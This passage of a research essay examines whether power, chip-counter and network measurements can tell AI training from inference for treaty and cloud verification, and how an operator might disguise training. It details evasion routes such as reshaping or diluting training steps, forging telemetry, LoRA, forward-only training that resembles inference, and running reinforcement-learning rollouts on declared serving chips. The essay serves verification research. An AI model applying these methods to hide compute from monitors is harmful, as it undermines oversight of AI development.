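# Disguising AI Training as Inference: How Well Workload Classification Holds Up Against a Cheater

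## What a workload classifier must tell apart, and who wants to defeat it

To train an AI model, a cluster of chips processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests without changing those weights. Both happen on the same kinds of chip, often in the same buildings. A workload classifier is a rule or statistical model that uses measurements of a chip or facility to classify what is running there as training, serving or something else, such as video rendering. In AI governance, a verifier (the party that takes the measurements and judges the result) would use one to check on an operator (the party that runs the chips), who may be cheating.

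The problem comes from proposals that treat training and serving differently. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring chips so that governments could enforce rules on large training runs at home and countries could check on each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep running existing models, but further training of those models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. This cap matters for disguise because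 the chips that serve a model already hold its weights.

Under the draft, any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must sit in a declared facility, where monitoring begins by determining whether the chips are training AI models or serving them. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The draft lets countries keep using the AI they have, but this depends on inspectors being able to tell training from serving.

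A classifier may not have long to detect a training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 H100s running as efficiently would need less than two weeks.

Domestic regulation faces the same problem, because many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these providers keep records for regulators and verify what their customers run. Their case study was a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A provider already knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the operations used, but it can't tell from this what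 kind of work the chips did. The same chip-hours could be used for one large training run, several small ones or a busy chatbot. A customer could also split a run across several providers to stay under the threshold at each. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the defence against such splitting fails unless every provider can recognise training on its own machines.

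### One training step and one served request

A training run repeats one cycle, called the training step. For a language model, each step starts with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model layer by layer, predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and compute how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and compute each weight's gradient, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.

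In a large run each chip, or group of chips, has worked on its own share of the batch, so the chips now exchange their gradients and combine them. Last comes the optimizer update, which changes the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the change. The next step then begins with the new weights.

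These phases draw different amounts of power. The two passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, while during the exchange of gradients the chips spend much of their time waiting for the network. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by a single chip and found that the optimizer update does most to make training stand out. Their explanation is that memory speed limits the update, which leaves it electrically quieter than the passes before it. In a synchronous run every chip also waits for the slowest one, so thousands of chips go through the cycle together and the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the cadence, the rate at which steps repeat, at about once a second. (Some of this pattern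 is physically necessary and some is only the cheapest way to train.)

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a long document and asks for a summary. The chips first process the entire prompt in one pass. This stage, called prefill, is short, involves heavy arithmetic and draws relatively high power. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, with another forward pass for each token. This stage is called decoding. A server does this for many users at once, and most serving software uses continuous batching, admitting new requests and dropping finished ones at every decoding step. Decoding is a loop, so it has some rhythm, but the batch changes constantly, and Kimpson and colleagues argue that this spreads the rhythm across a broad band of frequencies.

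Training and inference both include a forward pass, so a classifier has to find evidence of the backward pass, the exchange of gradients or the weight update.

### Four places to measure

The chip's own counters are the cheapest source. Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and a few other readings through a standard software library, and Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these once a second without measurably slowing the job. None of the nine contains the customer's code or data. The trouble is that software on the operator's machine does the reading. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator could invent the values, or replay a recording of permitted work while a hidden job runs. (If the verifier is a cloud provider and the suspect is its customer, this matters much less, because the provider's own software reads the counters.)

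A probe on the power cable avoids that software. It picks up a side channel, a physical trace of the computation outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the conductors that feed a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. This gave them one signal, compared with nine from the counters, but in enough detail to show the separate phases of a step. The probe measures changes in the current but not its steady level. The verifier owns the probe, but someone has to attach it inside the operator's building and keep the operator from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require inspectors on site more or less continuously.

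A verifier can also measure power from further away, with a meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues consider a meter that takes around ten readings a second, a million times fewer than the probe. Each reading combines the power used by everything behind the meter, including unrelated jobs, and the power supplies in between may smooth the signal further. The pattern that remains is mainly the alternation between computing and communicating. The verifier can own this instrument too, and needs only one meter where it might otherwise need thousands of probes.

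The fourth place is the network. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe network taps, devices that intercept the data that chips send one another. A tap could show how much data moves, when, and between which machines, and in its stronger versions the verifier would check the contents against the work the operator has declared. Who controls a tap is less clear than it is for a power meter. Baker and colleagues count it among the devices that both sides could vet and then attach from outside. Kimpson and colleagues, with Baker again among the authors, put it with the channels that require trust in the operator's hardware or staff. I would guess

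 that the answer depends on who builds the tap and whether all of the traffic has to pass through it.

### Who cheats, and how

Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One is a cloud tenant, who rents time on a provider's chips and controls only the software that runs inside the rental. The provider controls the underlying operating system, the hardware and the instruments. Heim and colleagues think a tenant could hardly alter the billing records, but could rewrite a job to change its power or network profile, which would probably slow the job down.

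The hardware operator is a company that owns its data centre, or a state backing one. It controls everything on its own side of the verifier's instruments, from the system software to the job schedule. For the most advanced models, this is probably the case that matters. Heim and colleagues observe that frontier research mostly happens at or with the largest cloud companies, and a provider has little reason to catch itself or a close partner.

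Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to classify a well-resourced state's chip activity from power draw and similar outside measurements. They say it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples to learn from. Rahman and Tajdari say nobody had tested the question systematically when they began their own experiments.

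Even a state is limited in how it can cheat. Shavit considers a "covert adversary", who breaks the rules only if he can still appear to comply. Such an operator cannot just disconnect the meter or turn the inspectors away. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation.

What the operator knows is separate from what it controls. An adaptive adversary changes the workload in response to the detector. A white-box adversary does this with knowledge of the detector's internals, and could be a tenant with a leaked copy of the classifier as easily as a state.

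There are broadly three ways to cheat. One is to reshape the workload. The chips still spend their time training, but the operator changes the timing or intensity of the steps so that they no longer look typical. Kimpson and colleagues argue that every such distortion slows training, makes the model learn less from the same computation, or both.

Dilution mixes the training steps with other work, often real inference, so that training fills a smaller share of what the verifier observes. This slows training. If training gets a tenth of the chips' time, the run that took less than two weeks on 1,000 H100s would take about four months, unless the operator uses ten times as many chips.

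Forgery falsifies the readings without changing the job. Gargiulo and Kulp write that no amount of work on the classifier will detect this, and Rahman and Tajdari in effect agree, since their results against a hardware operator assume chips that prevent tampering with the counters. Protecting against forged readings is thus a hardware security problem. Reshaping and dilution are forms of disguise, in which the operator arranges for genuine readings to mislead. Whether the verifier notices depends on the classifier.

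### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose a verifier collects 10,000 samples, each a short stretch of measurements. In 100 of them the chips were training, and in the other 9,900 they were doing permitted work. The detection rate is the share of the 100 training samples that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 9,900 permitted samples that it flags.

Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier has a detection rate of 98.90% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. At those rates, it would produce 99 correct detections and 303 false alarms on the imaginary samples, so about three in four flagged samples would be innocent work. Its accuracy, the share of all samples it sorts correctly, would be 97.0%.

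If a disguise cuts the detection rate to 50%, the verifier misses half of the training, but accuracy falls only from 97.0% to 96.5%. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The mix of samples matters just as much for published figures. About 62% of the runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded were training, a far higher share than a verifier should expect at facilities that mostly serve models. Their reported accuracy of 98.2% would therefore not carry over to such a facility, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

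The two rates also come from different populations. The false-alarm rate depends on the variety of permitted work that honest operators run, while the detection rate depends on which training samples the researchers tested. A cheater can produce samples they didn't test.

Most classifiers output a score, and a verifier who lowers the alarm threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms in order to miss less training, and a cloud provider to prefer the opposite because its false alarms affect paying customers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

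Kimpson and colleagues treat the trade-off as a hypothesis test. Their default assumption is that the facility is running its declared workload. They fix the false-alarm rate at 1% and measure how much training the detector catches. That rate applies to each five-minute sample, and a day of monitoring yields 288 samples, so an honest facility would set off about three false alarms a day.

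## What training must do physically and what it merely tends to do

An operator can hide a trace of training only if training still works without it. Some traces follow from the mathematics of gradient-based learning. Others result from choices that make training fast or convenient, and an operator who accepts a slower run can alter or remove them.

### Three times the arithmetic per token

Nearly all of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. For each token, the chip multiplies every weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so a forward pass through a model with N weights (also called parameters) takes about 2N operations per token.

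The backward pass computes two things for every layer: the gradient for the layer's weights, which the optimizer needs, and the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs before it can compute its own. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide to running large models, shows that each takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the total for training is

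2N + 4N = 6N operations per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate, which has been standard since. It leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, because its arithmetic also depends on the length of the text. Including attention would keep the ratio at three to one, since its backward pass also takes twice the arithmetic of its forward pass.

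This is the most reliable of the proposed signatures, because anyone who trains by backpropagation, the standard method just described, has to do the extra 4N.

### Why the extra energy doesn't identify training

Rahman and Tajdari base an argument about energy on this ratio. They write that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An evader can move the energy around or train less, but can't make the energy per token equal without giving up the weight updates. They call this a fundamental constraint and expect energy to matter more as evaders learn to defeat other features.

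A chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can serve a model with 100 billion parameters at about 2,000 tokens a second, because serving takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the same chip can train on about 667 tokens a second. These rates assume that serving keeps the chip as busy as training does, which is roughly true of prefill but not of decoding. Under that assumption, the chip does the same number of operations each second and draws similar power either way, so a power meter would not show the threefold difference in tokens.

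The verifier therefore needs a token count from another source. If the operator declares that the chip served 58 million tokens in a day, but the chip used enough energy to serve 173 million, the discrepancy would be worth investigating. But an operator who writes its own logs can declare 173 million. It can also declare a larger model, because serving a 300-billion-parameter model at 667 tokens a second takes exactly as much arithmetic as training the 100-billion-parameter one at the same rate. The energy argument works if the verifier has trustworthy evidence of both the token count and the model, but the verifier is then checking declared work rather than recognising a type of workload.

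Rahman and Tajdari's classifier makes little use of the argument when separating training from inference, where it would matter most. The first stage separates AI work from everything else. The second separates training from inference, but it doesn't receive absolute levels of power or memory. They removed these partly so that an evader couldn't pass by matching the levels of permitted work. They list cumulative energy among the features they added against disguised training, but energy over a fixed window is average power multiplied by the length of the window, so a busy server can match it.

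They also cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where inference drew less power than training. Those measurements reflect how companies usually serve models, but an operator with a backlog of long documents to process could run its chips much harder during inference.

### Arithmetic intensity

Another candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Training handles thousands of tokens at once, so the chip reads a weight from memory and uses it many times. Decoding has low intensity because the chip must read the weights again for every new token, but prefill is much closer to training.

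To measure how much the ranges overlap, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on one model of H100 and compared their intensity with that of a reference set of training jobs. The configurations came from six families: two kinds of image-recognition model, prefill, decoding, models with reduced numerical precision, and a training job with its backward pass and optimizer removed. Of these configurations, 101 (35%) fell inside the training range. Some image models did so only when the batch was large enough, and others did so with a single image at a time. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while decoding differed because memory traffic limits it.

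Rahman and Tajdari looked for awkward cases, so the 35% does not predict the rate of false alarms, but it does rule out a fixed threshold. They turned instead to patterns over time: how strongly power and memory readings repeat, how much they vary, and how soon memory use levels off. These patterns separated honest workloads that intensity could not. But physics constrains the amount of arithmetic training needs far more tightly than its timing, which the operator controls.

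### Memory, updates, exchange and rhythm

The backward pass needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, to compute gradients, but training doesn't have to store them until then. In an example from *How To Scale Your Model*, storing every activation for a 64-layer model with four million tokens in a batch would take about 84 terabytes. Developers therefore discard many activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts this as one additional forward pass, which raises the total from 6N to 8N operations per token.

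An operator can also process the batch in smaller pieces and add up their gradients before a single update, a common technique called gradient accumulation. Memory use therefore usually swells during each training step but doesn't have to, and removing the swell takes at most about a third more arithmetic if recomputation is enough. Memory use also grows during serving, because a server keeps a record of each conversation to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. In another of the guide's examples, this record takes 8 GiB for one conversation of 8,000 tokens.

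The usual optimizer, AdamW, also takes up memory because it keeps two running averages for every weight, in addition to the weight and its gradient. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory for training at 3.5 to 9 times that for inference. Gradient-based training can work without the running averages, as the simple update rule in the previous section does, but developers keep them because large language models train better that way.

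The averages don't have to be stored on the chip either. *CTRL* (2026) describes a training system that keeps this data in the host computer's memory and brings it onto the chip as needed. In its example, the data would have taken 30.5 GiB on a chip with 24 GiB of memory. With the data on the host, training and text generation together used at most 23.5 GiB of the chip's memory. Moving the data adds traffic between host and chip, which appears in the counters that Rahman and Tajdari read.

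Training must, by definition, change the weights somewhere, but the quiet interval that Gargiulo and Kulp found distinctive results from how the optimizer changes them. AdamW performs only about a dozen operations per weight on the numbers it moves through memory. An operator can make updates rarer by accumulating gradients for longer, or split each update into pieces with other work in between. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested such splitting on four models, training throughput fell by 28% to 56%.

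A single chip can train without exchanging gradients, but it would need decades to reach the draft treaty's limit. A large run therefore needs many chips, which must combine their updates. How often they do so and how much data they send are design choices with tradeoffs, and low-communication training can greatly reduce the traffic. Heavy traffic doesn't prove that chips are training, because a model too large for one chip also generates it during inference.

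A regular cadence is the least necessary of training's signatures. Updates must come in order, because each gradient depends on the weights that the last update produced, but they don't have to come at equal intervals. The intervals are equal because developers use batches of equal size and make all chips wait for the slowest, which is efficient. An operator willing to accept some idle time can vary the intervals, although a meter may still be able to track a drifting rhythm.

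### LoRA

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, weakens several of these signatures at once. It freezes a model's original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. If the large matrix has m rows and n columns, it holds mn numbers, while the thin ones hold r(m + n) in total, where r is a small number that the developer chooses. With m and n both 8,192 and r set to 16, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many.

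LoRA's frozen weights need no gradients, so roughly half of the backward pass disappears. The other half remains because training the thin matrices in earlier layers still requires gradients for each layer's inputs. By the derivation above, LoRA should take about 4N operations per token, which is twice as many as inference, while full training takes three times as many. Optimizer memory and gradient traffic shrink even more because they scale with the size of the thin matrices. The update is also much shorter. Gargiulo and Kulp found that LoRA diluted with inference was the hardest disguise to detect, as did Rahman and Tajdari.

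LoRA normally adapts an existing model and restricts how that model can change. This makes it more of a problem for the draft treaty's cap on further training of existing models than for its ban on large new ones.

### Learning from forward passes alone

Some methods have no backward pass. In zeroth-order optimization, the trainer shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction, measures the model's error, shifts them the opposite way and measures again. If θ stands for the weights, F for the error, u for the random direction and ε for the size of the shift, the estimated gradient is

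ĝ = u × [F(θ + εu) − F(θ − εu)] / 2ε.

The bracket measures whether the error rises or falls along u, and the weights then move in whichever direction along u reduces the error. In evolution strategies, a closely related method, the trainer scores a population of randomly altered models and combines the alterations, counting those that scored well most heavily.

These methods don't need stored activations, and their simplest forms don't need optimizer memory either. Evolution strategies can also avoid exchanging gradients. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), each worker sends only its scores, because the others can regenerate its random changes from a shared starting number. The system ran at up to 91% of the throughput of pure inference.

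Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, brought training even closer to inference. A complete training step on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, took only 1.16% longer than the matching inference. The test passes could share a batch with ordinary customer requests. A classifier that looks for a backward pass would find none, and the remaining difference in running time is probably far smaller than the ordinary variation between servers.

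A random direction contains very little information about the best one. Ma and colleagues give the expected alignment between a single estimate and the true gradient as about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights being trained and 1 would be perfect alignment. That is about 0.00004 for their 355-million-parameter model and would be about 0.0000025 for a model with 100 billion parameters. Averaging many estimates improves the alignment, but each estimate takes more forward passes.

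When Ma and colleagues tried to train the 355-million-parameter model from scratch with zeroth-order optimization, its loss, a measure of prediction error, stalled near 8.5 after the first few thousand steps. With AdamW, the loss fell below 3.0 in the same total number of steps. A loss of 8.5 corresponds to choosing among roughly 4,900 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.0 to choosing among about 20.

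*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) explains why keeping the gradient estimate equally accurate takes so much more compute as a model grows. The number of random directions must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and the compute for each forward pass grows in the same proportion. The compute per step therefore grows with the square of the model's size, so a model a thousand times larger would need a million times as much.

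They get around this by dividing the model into experts that train separately on different parts of the data and exchange nothing. At the same budget of about 150 GPU-hours, two experts did better than one undivided model. But both versions had only 8.4 million parameters in total, and separate experts can't learn from one another. Chaubard and colleagues also cite zeroth-order training of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with evolution strategies and beat a backpropagation baseline. However, their largest run took around 180 times the baseline's GPU-hours, and the baseline used plain gradient descent rather than AdamW.

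Forward-only methods can, however, fine-tune large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30 model variants. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 31% to 67%, while the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried reached 55%. Ma and colleagues attribute the success of forward-only fine-tuning to its ability to confine the search to a few parameters, but that can't fully explain this result, because Qiu and colleagues searched over all of them.

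Results on other tasks are similar. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, raising its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. If each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second throughout, the run used about 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly half a percent of what the draft treaty would allow for further training. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reports results for models with up to 30 billion parameters.

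It is less clear how much extra arithmetic evolution strategies need. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) estimates that they took 3.7 times as much as GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, and 11 times as much in a longer version. The estimate doesn't separately count the arithmetic used to generate GRPO's answers. Including it would reduce the 3.7 to about 3.

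This kind of training may also reduce model quality. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models lost earlier abilities as training went on. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that this could be ordinary overfitting, because the result came from one model, one training task, a small training set and one test of other abilities. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether the training method causes the loss.

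Forward-only methods don't currently offer a plausible way to hide the training of a large new model, but they already work at a useful scale for modifying an existing one. Ma and colleagues also used them in training from scratch. One machine computes exact gradients by backpropagation, while idle serving chips run forward passes to estimate how far each weight can safely move. On a 770-million-parameter model, this method reached AdamW's final loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5.

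The serving chips in such an arrangement help to train the model, though they never run a backward pass or update a weight. The best speed-up was 2.2 times, and the arrangement still needs a real training machine. Ma and colleagues only emulated the serving chips, using the same eight H100s that did the training, and assumed that the network wouldn't be a bottleneck. A real deployment would send out a copy of the model and return a result as large as a gradient at every step, and a cheater would have to explain all that traffic.

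### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method heavily to teach existing models to reason. The writing stage, called rollout, is ordinary prefill and decoding, so a large part of even an undisguised training run is physically the same as inference.

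Rollout's share of a reinforcement learning run depends mostly on the length of the answers. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the first 60 steps of a run on a 32-billion-parameter model. Rollout took 49% of the time, and 58% when they lengthened the answers. *BatchGen* (2026) puts the share at 60% to 80%, and *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollout uses 70% of computing resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens.

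Rollout's share of the operations is much smaller than its share of the time. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from it about 6N, so rollout accounts for at most a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes so long because decoding is limited by memory access. That extra time casts doubt on the claim that training on a token takes three times the energy of serving it. In the run that Gholipour et al. timed, generating the answers took nearly as long as scoring them, learning from them and distributing the new weights combined. Even if the chips drew only half as much power during generation, learning from those answers would have used at most about twice the energy of generating them.

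The timing also matters for sampling. According to *SortedRL*, a single rollout for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings last five seconds and Kimpson and colleagues

 use samples of five minutes, so either could fall entirely within a rollout. A classifier that labelled such a sample as inference would be correct about the sample and wrong about the run.

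Some developers run rollouts and learning on separate groups of chips. The rollout chips never run a backward pass, and the main sign that they belong to a training run is that they regularly receive new weights. An operator could keep a small hidden cluster for the learning and do the rollouts on declared serving chips, where a workload classifier would correctly report inference. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that inference counts towards a training limit, because measuring the chip can't settle it.

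*CTRL* does the opposite and runs training and inference on every chip at once, so that neither has to wait for the other. For most kinds of training, adding inference as a disguise slows the run. Here the run needs the inference anyway, and its designers mixed the two to make training faster.

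## Accuracy measured on honest workloads

Most research on recognising computer workloads had purposes unrelated to AI agreements, such as detecting misuse of a supercomputer, warning companies that rivals could copy their models, or fitting more servers into a building. Researchers recorded honest workloads, meaning ones that nobody had disguised, and measured how well a classifier could sort them. Their results show how much a verifier could learn from power, chip counters or magnetic fields under good conditions. But most of the early studies tried to identify a program or a neural network, and few tried to tell training from inference.

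### Programs on a supercomputer

In 2014, researchers mined digital currency on a US National Science Foundation supercomputer. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) cite this case as the kind of misuse they wanted administrators to spot from electricity use alone. They attached one sensor to the power supply of a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. The rack ran 50 repetitions of each of 12 benchmark programs, which mimic scientific calculations such as fluid dynamics. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, then labelled each eight-second stretch of the recordings.

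Two programs finished too quickly to classify. Of the other ten, the classifier recognised three perfectly and three more with an F-score above 0.85. The F-score combines the share of a program's samples that the classifier finds with the share of that program's labels that are right, and 1 is perfect. In the worst cases, the classifier found only 3% of one program's samples, and only 17% of the samples it labelled as an integer-sorting program were right, although it found every sample from that program. It also had trouble with a program whose current stayed nearly constant.

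A real rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert imitated this by adding recordings together, since the currents of separate computers add up. Average accuracy fell as they added jobs, but they could still identify a program that drew a lot of power about 93% of the time with ten other programs added. This is mildly encouraging for a verifier with a single meter, because a large training run would probably be among the jobs drawing the most power through it.

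The rack had no AI chips, and none of the programs trained a model. The 2021 paper *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, by Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, also proposed using power draw to monitor supercomputer jobs without interfering with them.

### Which neural network

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster of Nvidia V100 AI chips. They invited other researchers to beat their scores at identifying the neural network in each job. Some of the 26 classes differed only in size. For example, nine were variants of one image-processing network.

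Each sample was a minute of readings from seven sensors on the chip, including power, temperature and memory use. The best method reduced each sample to 28 numbers, which measured how much each sensor's readings varied and how each pair of sensors varied together, and classified them with a random forest. This method identified the right network in 93.0% of test samples from the middle of a job, but in only 81.8% of samples from the first minute. Tang and colleagues suspect that different jobs look alike while they are still loading and preparing data.

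All 3,430 jobs were training runs. Even a perfect score on this challenge would be no evidence that a classifier can recognise inference.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) left the opposite gap in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, because they recorded only inference. They tested whether someone near a machine could steal the design of the network running on it. They placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and sampled it 47,000 times a second. A GPU finishes one operation of a network before it starts the next, and during the brief pause between them the current drops sharply, which weakens the magnetic field. A classifier trained on 500 networks could therefore divide the signal into operations and identify each one.

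The method from Maia and colleagues reached an overall accuracy of 96.8% on one model of GPU. It reconstructed the exact sequence of operations for 40 of the 64 test networks. They suggest that it could also work during training if an attacker filtered out the signals from the backward pass, which a verifier would want to keep.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also deals with inference. It aims to let an overseer check claims about a model, such as its size, without seeing the model itself, by using timing and other measurements from a GPU running the model. Checking a model's claimed size is a different task from telling inference from training.

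### Training or serving

In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), Patel, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft's cloud business made an early comparison of training and serving at scale. They compared power draw in two kinds of production cluster, one for training language models and one for serving them to users interactively. They wanted to find out how many more servers a cloud provider could safely connect to an existing power supply. They call their system for doing this POLCA, and an earlier version of the work appeared in 2023.

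The power draw of the training clusters swung every few seconds and could jump within two seconds by 37.5% of the capacity the provider had set aside. The largest jump in the inference clusters was 9%, and their power draw mostly followed the daily rhythm of their users. Power draw peaked at 97% of capacity in the training clusters and 79% in the inference clusters.

Much of this difference appears only across a whole cluster. On a single server, prefill pushes the chips to their rated power or beyond, just as training does. But all the chips in a training job reach their peaks together. Inference servers receive requests at different times, so their peaks average out across the cluster. A verifier with one meter per cluster could therefore see a difference in peak power that a verifier with one meter per server would miss.

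Patel and colleagues did not build a classifier, so they report no detection rate. A rule that flagged any jump above 20% would separate the training and inference clusters they describe. But these clusters belonged to one provider, and the inference clusters handled users' requests in real time rather than processing a backlog of documents.

Power draw during training also varied widely between models. Patel and colleagues had too few chips for full training, so they recorded power while fine-tuning three models on an eight-chip server. At the end of each training step, power fell to 75% of the chips' rated level for one model, to 50% for another and to 20%, the idle level, for the third. A classifier trained only on data from the third model might not recognise the first model's workload as training.

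A 2026 workshop paper, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, tested how well a signature learned from one model applies to others. It used a one-class model, which learns from examples of a single kind of work and measures how far new recordings are from them. The examples were power recordings of training runs with Llama, Meta's family of open language models, on a single GPU. Recordings of training runs with Qwen, an Alibaba family absent from the examples, were close to these examples. Recordings of inference were further away, as were those of training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Recordings of training BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, were near the boundary.

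The Qwen result is good news for a verifier, who can't expect to have recordings of every model. The ResNet-50 result is less welcome, because the method put ResNet-50 training outside the boundary along with inference, even though it involves a backward pass and weight updates like any other training. The method recognised only training that resembles Llama's. That may be enough for a rule about language models, but BERT's position suggests that the resemblance is a matter of degree. Wherever the verifier draws the boundary, unusual kinds of training will be the first to fall outside it.

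Rahman and Tajdari used labelled examples of training and inference to train a classifier to distinguish the two directly, and it reached 98.2% accuracy.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

Comparing the accuracies of chip counters (98.2%), a magnetic sensor (96.8%) and the MIT method (93.0%) means very little, because some of the tasks are much easier to guess than others. Always guessing the most common network in Tang and colleagues' data would be right about 7% of the time, while always guessing "training" for the runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded would be right about 62% of the time. Relative to guessing, 93.0% on Tang and colleagues' task is arguably the more impressive result.

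Tang and colleagues measured how well a classifier could tell 26 classes of training apart, not whether it could tell training from inference. Their data contained only training, so merging the classes into one would have raised their accuracy to 100%. A classifier could also separate training from inference perfectly without being able to identify a single network. The studies also scored different units of activity. Maia and colleagues scored an instant within one inference, Copos and Peisert scored eight seconds of a rack's current, and Tang and colleagues scored a minute of one chip's work.

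*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses a simpler question, whether a GPU is running any large workload. The proposed method gives the chip cryptographic puzzles that take a predictable time to solve and checks for signs that other work is competing for the chip's resources. It might reveal that a supposedly idle chip is in use, but it isn't meant to identify the work, and the paper doesn't quantify false alarms or missed detections.

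### What makes the scores too high

Some of these scores would probably fall in a real facility even if every operator were honest, because several of the tests used workloads similar to those the classifiers had been trained on.

Tang and colleagues' 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings, because a job that ran on several chips gave one recording per chip. They used 80% of the recordings to train the classifier and 20% to test it, but they don't say whether they kept all the recordings from a job together. If they split the recordings at random, a test recording from a job with five recordings would have about a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of having at least one of the other four in the training data. Chips working on the same job behave very similarly, so the classifier could do well by matching test recordings to training recordings from the same job. Splitting the data by job would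 show how much of the 93.0% depends on this.

Copos and Peisert's data had a milder form of the same problem. They gave each program the same input in all 50 runs, so a test run nearly repeated the runs the classifier had learned from. They leave different inputs, program versions and compiler settings to future work.

The choice of which result to report can also raise a score. Tang and colleagues also tested neural networks as classifiers, and for each one they reported the highest validation accuracy it reached during training. The highest of many measurements is partly luck, and a verifier can't select it afterward because it has to fix the classifier before seeing the workloads it must classify.

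A high average can also hide low accuracy on some operations. About three quarters of the signal samples behind Maia and colleagues' 96.8% came from convolution, the main operation in image-recognition networks, and the classifier found 99.6% of those. It found only 51% to 58% of the samples from three lighter operations. With all 12 types of operation weighted equally, the average share found was about 80%. This mattered little to Maia and colleagues, because convolution takes up most of the time in such networks, but it would matter to a verifier, because operations such as the optimizer update can take up a small part of a training step.

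#### New chips and new software

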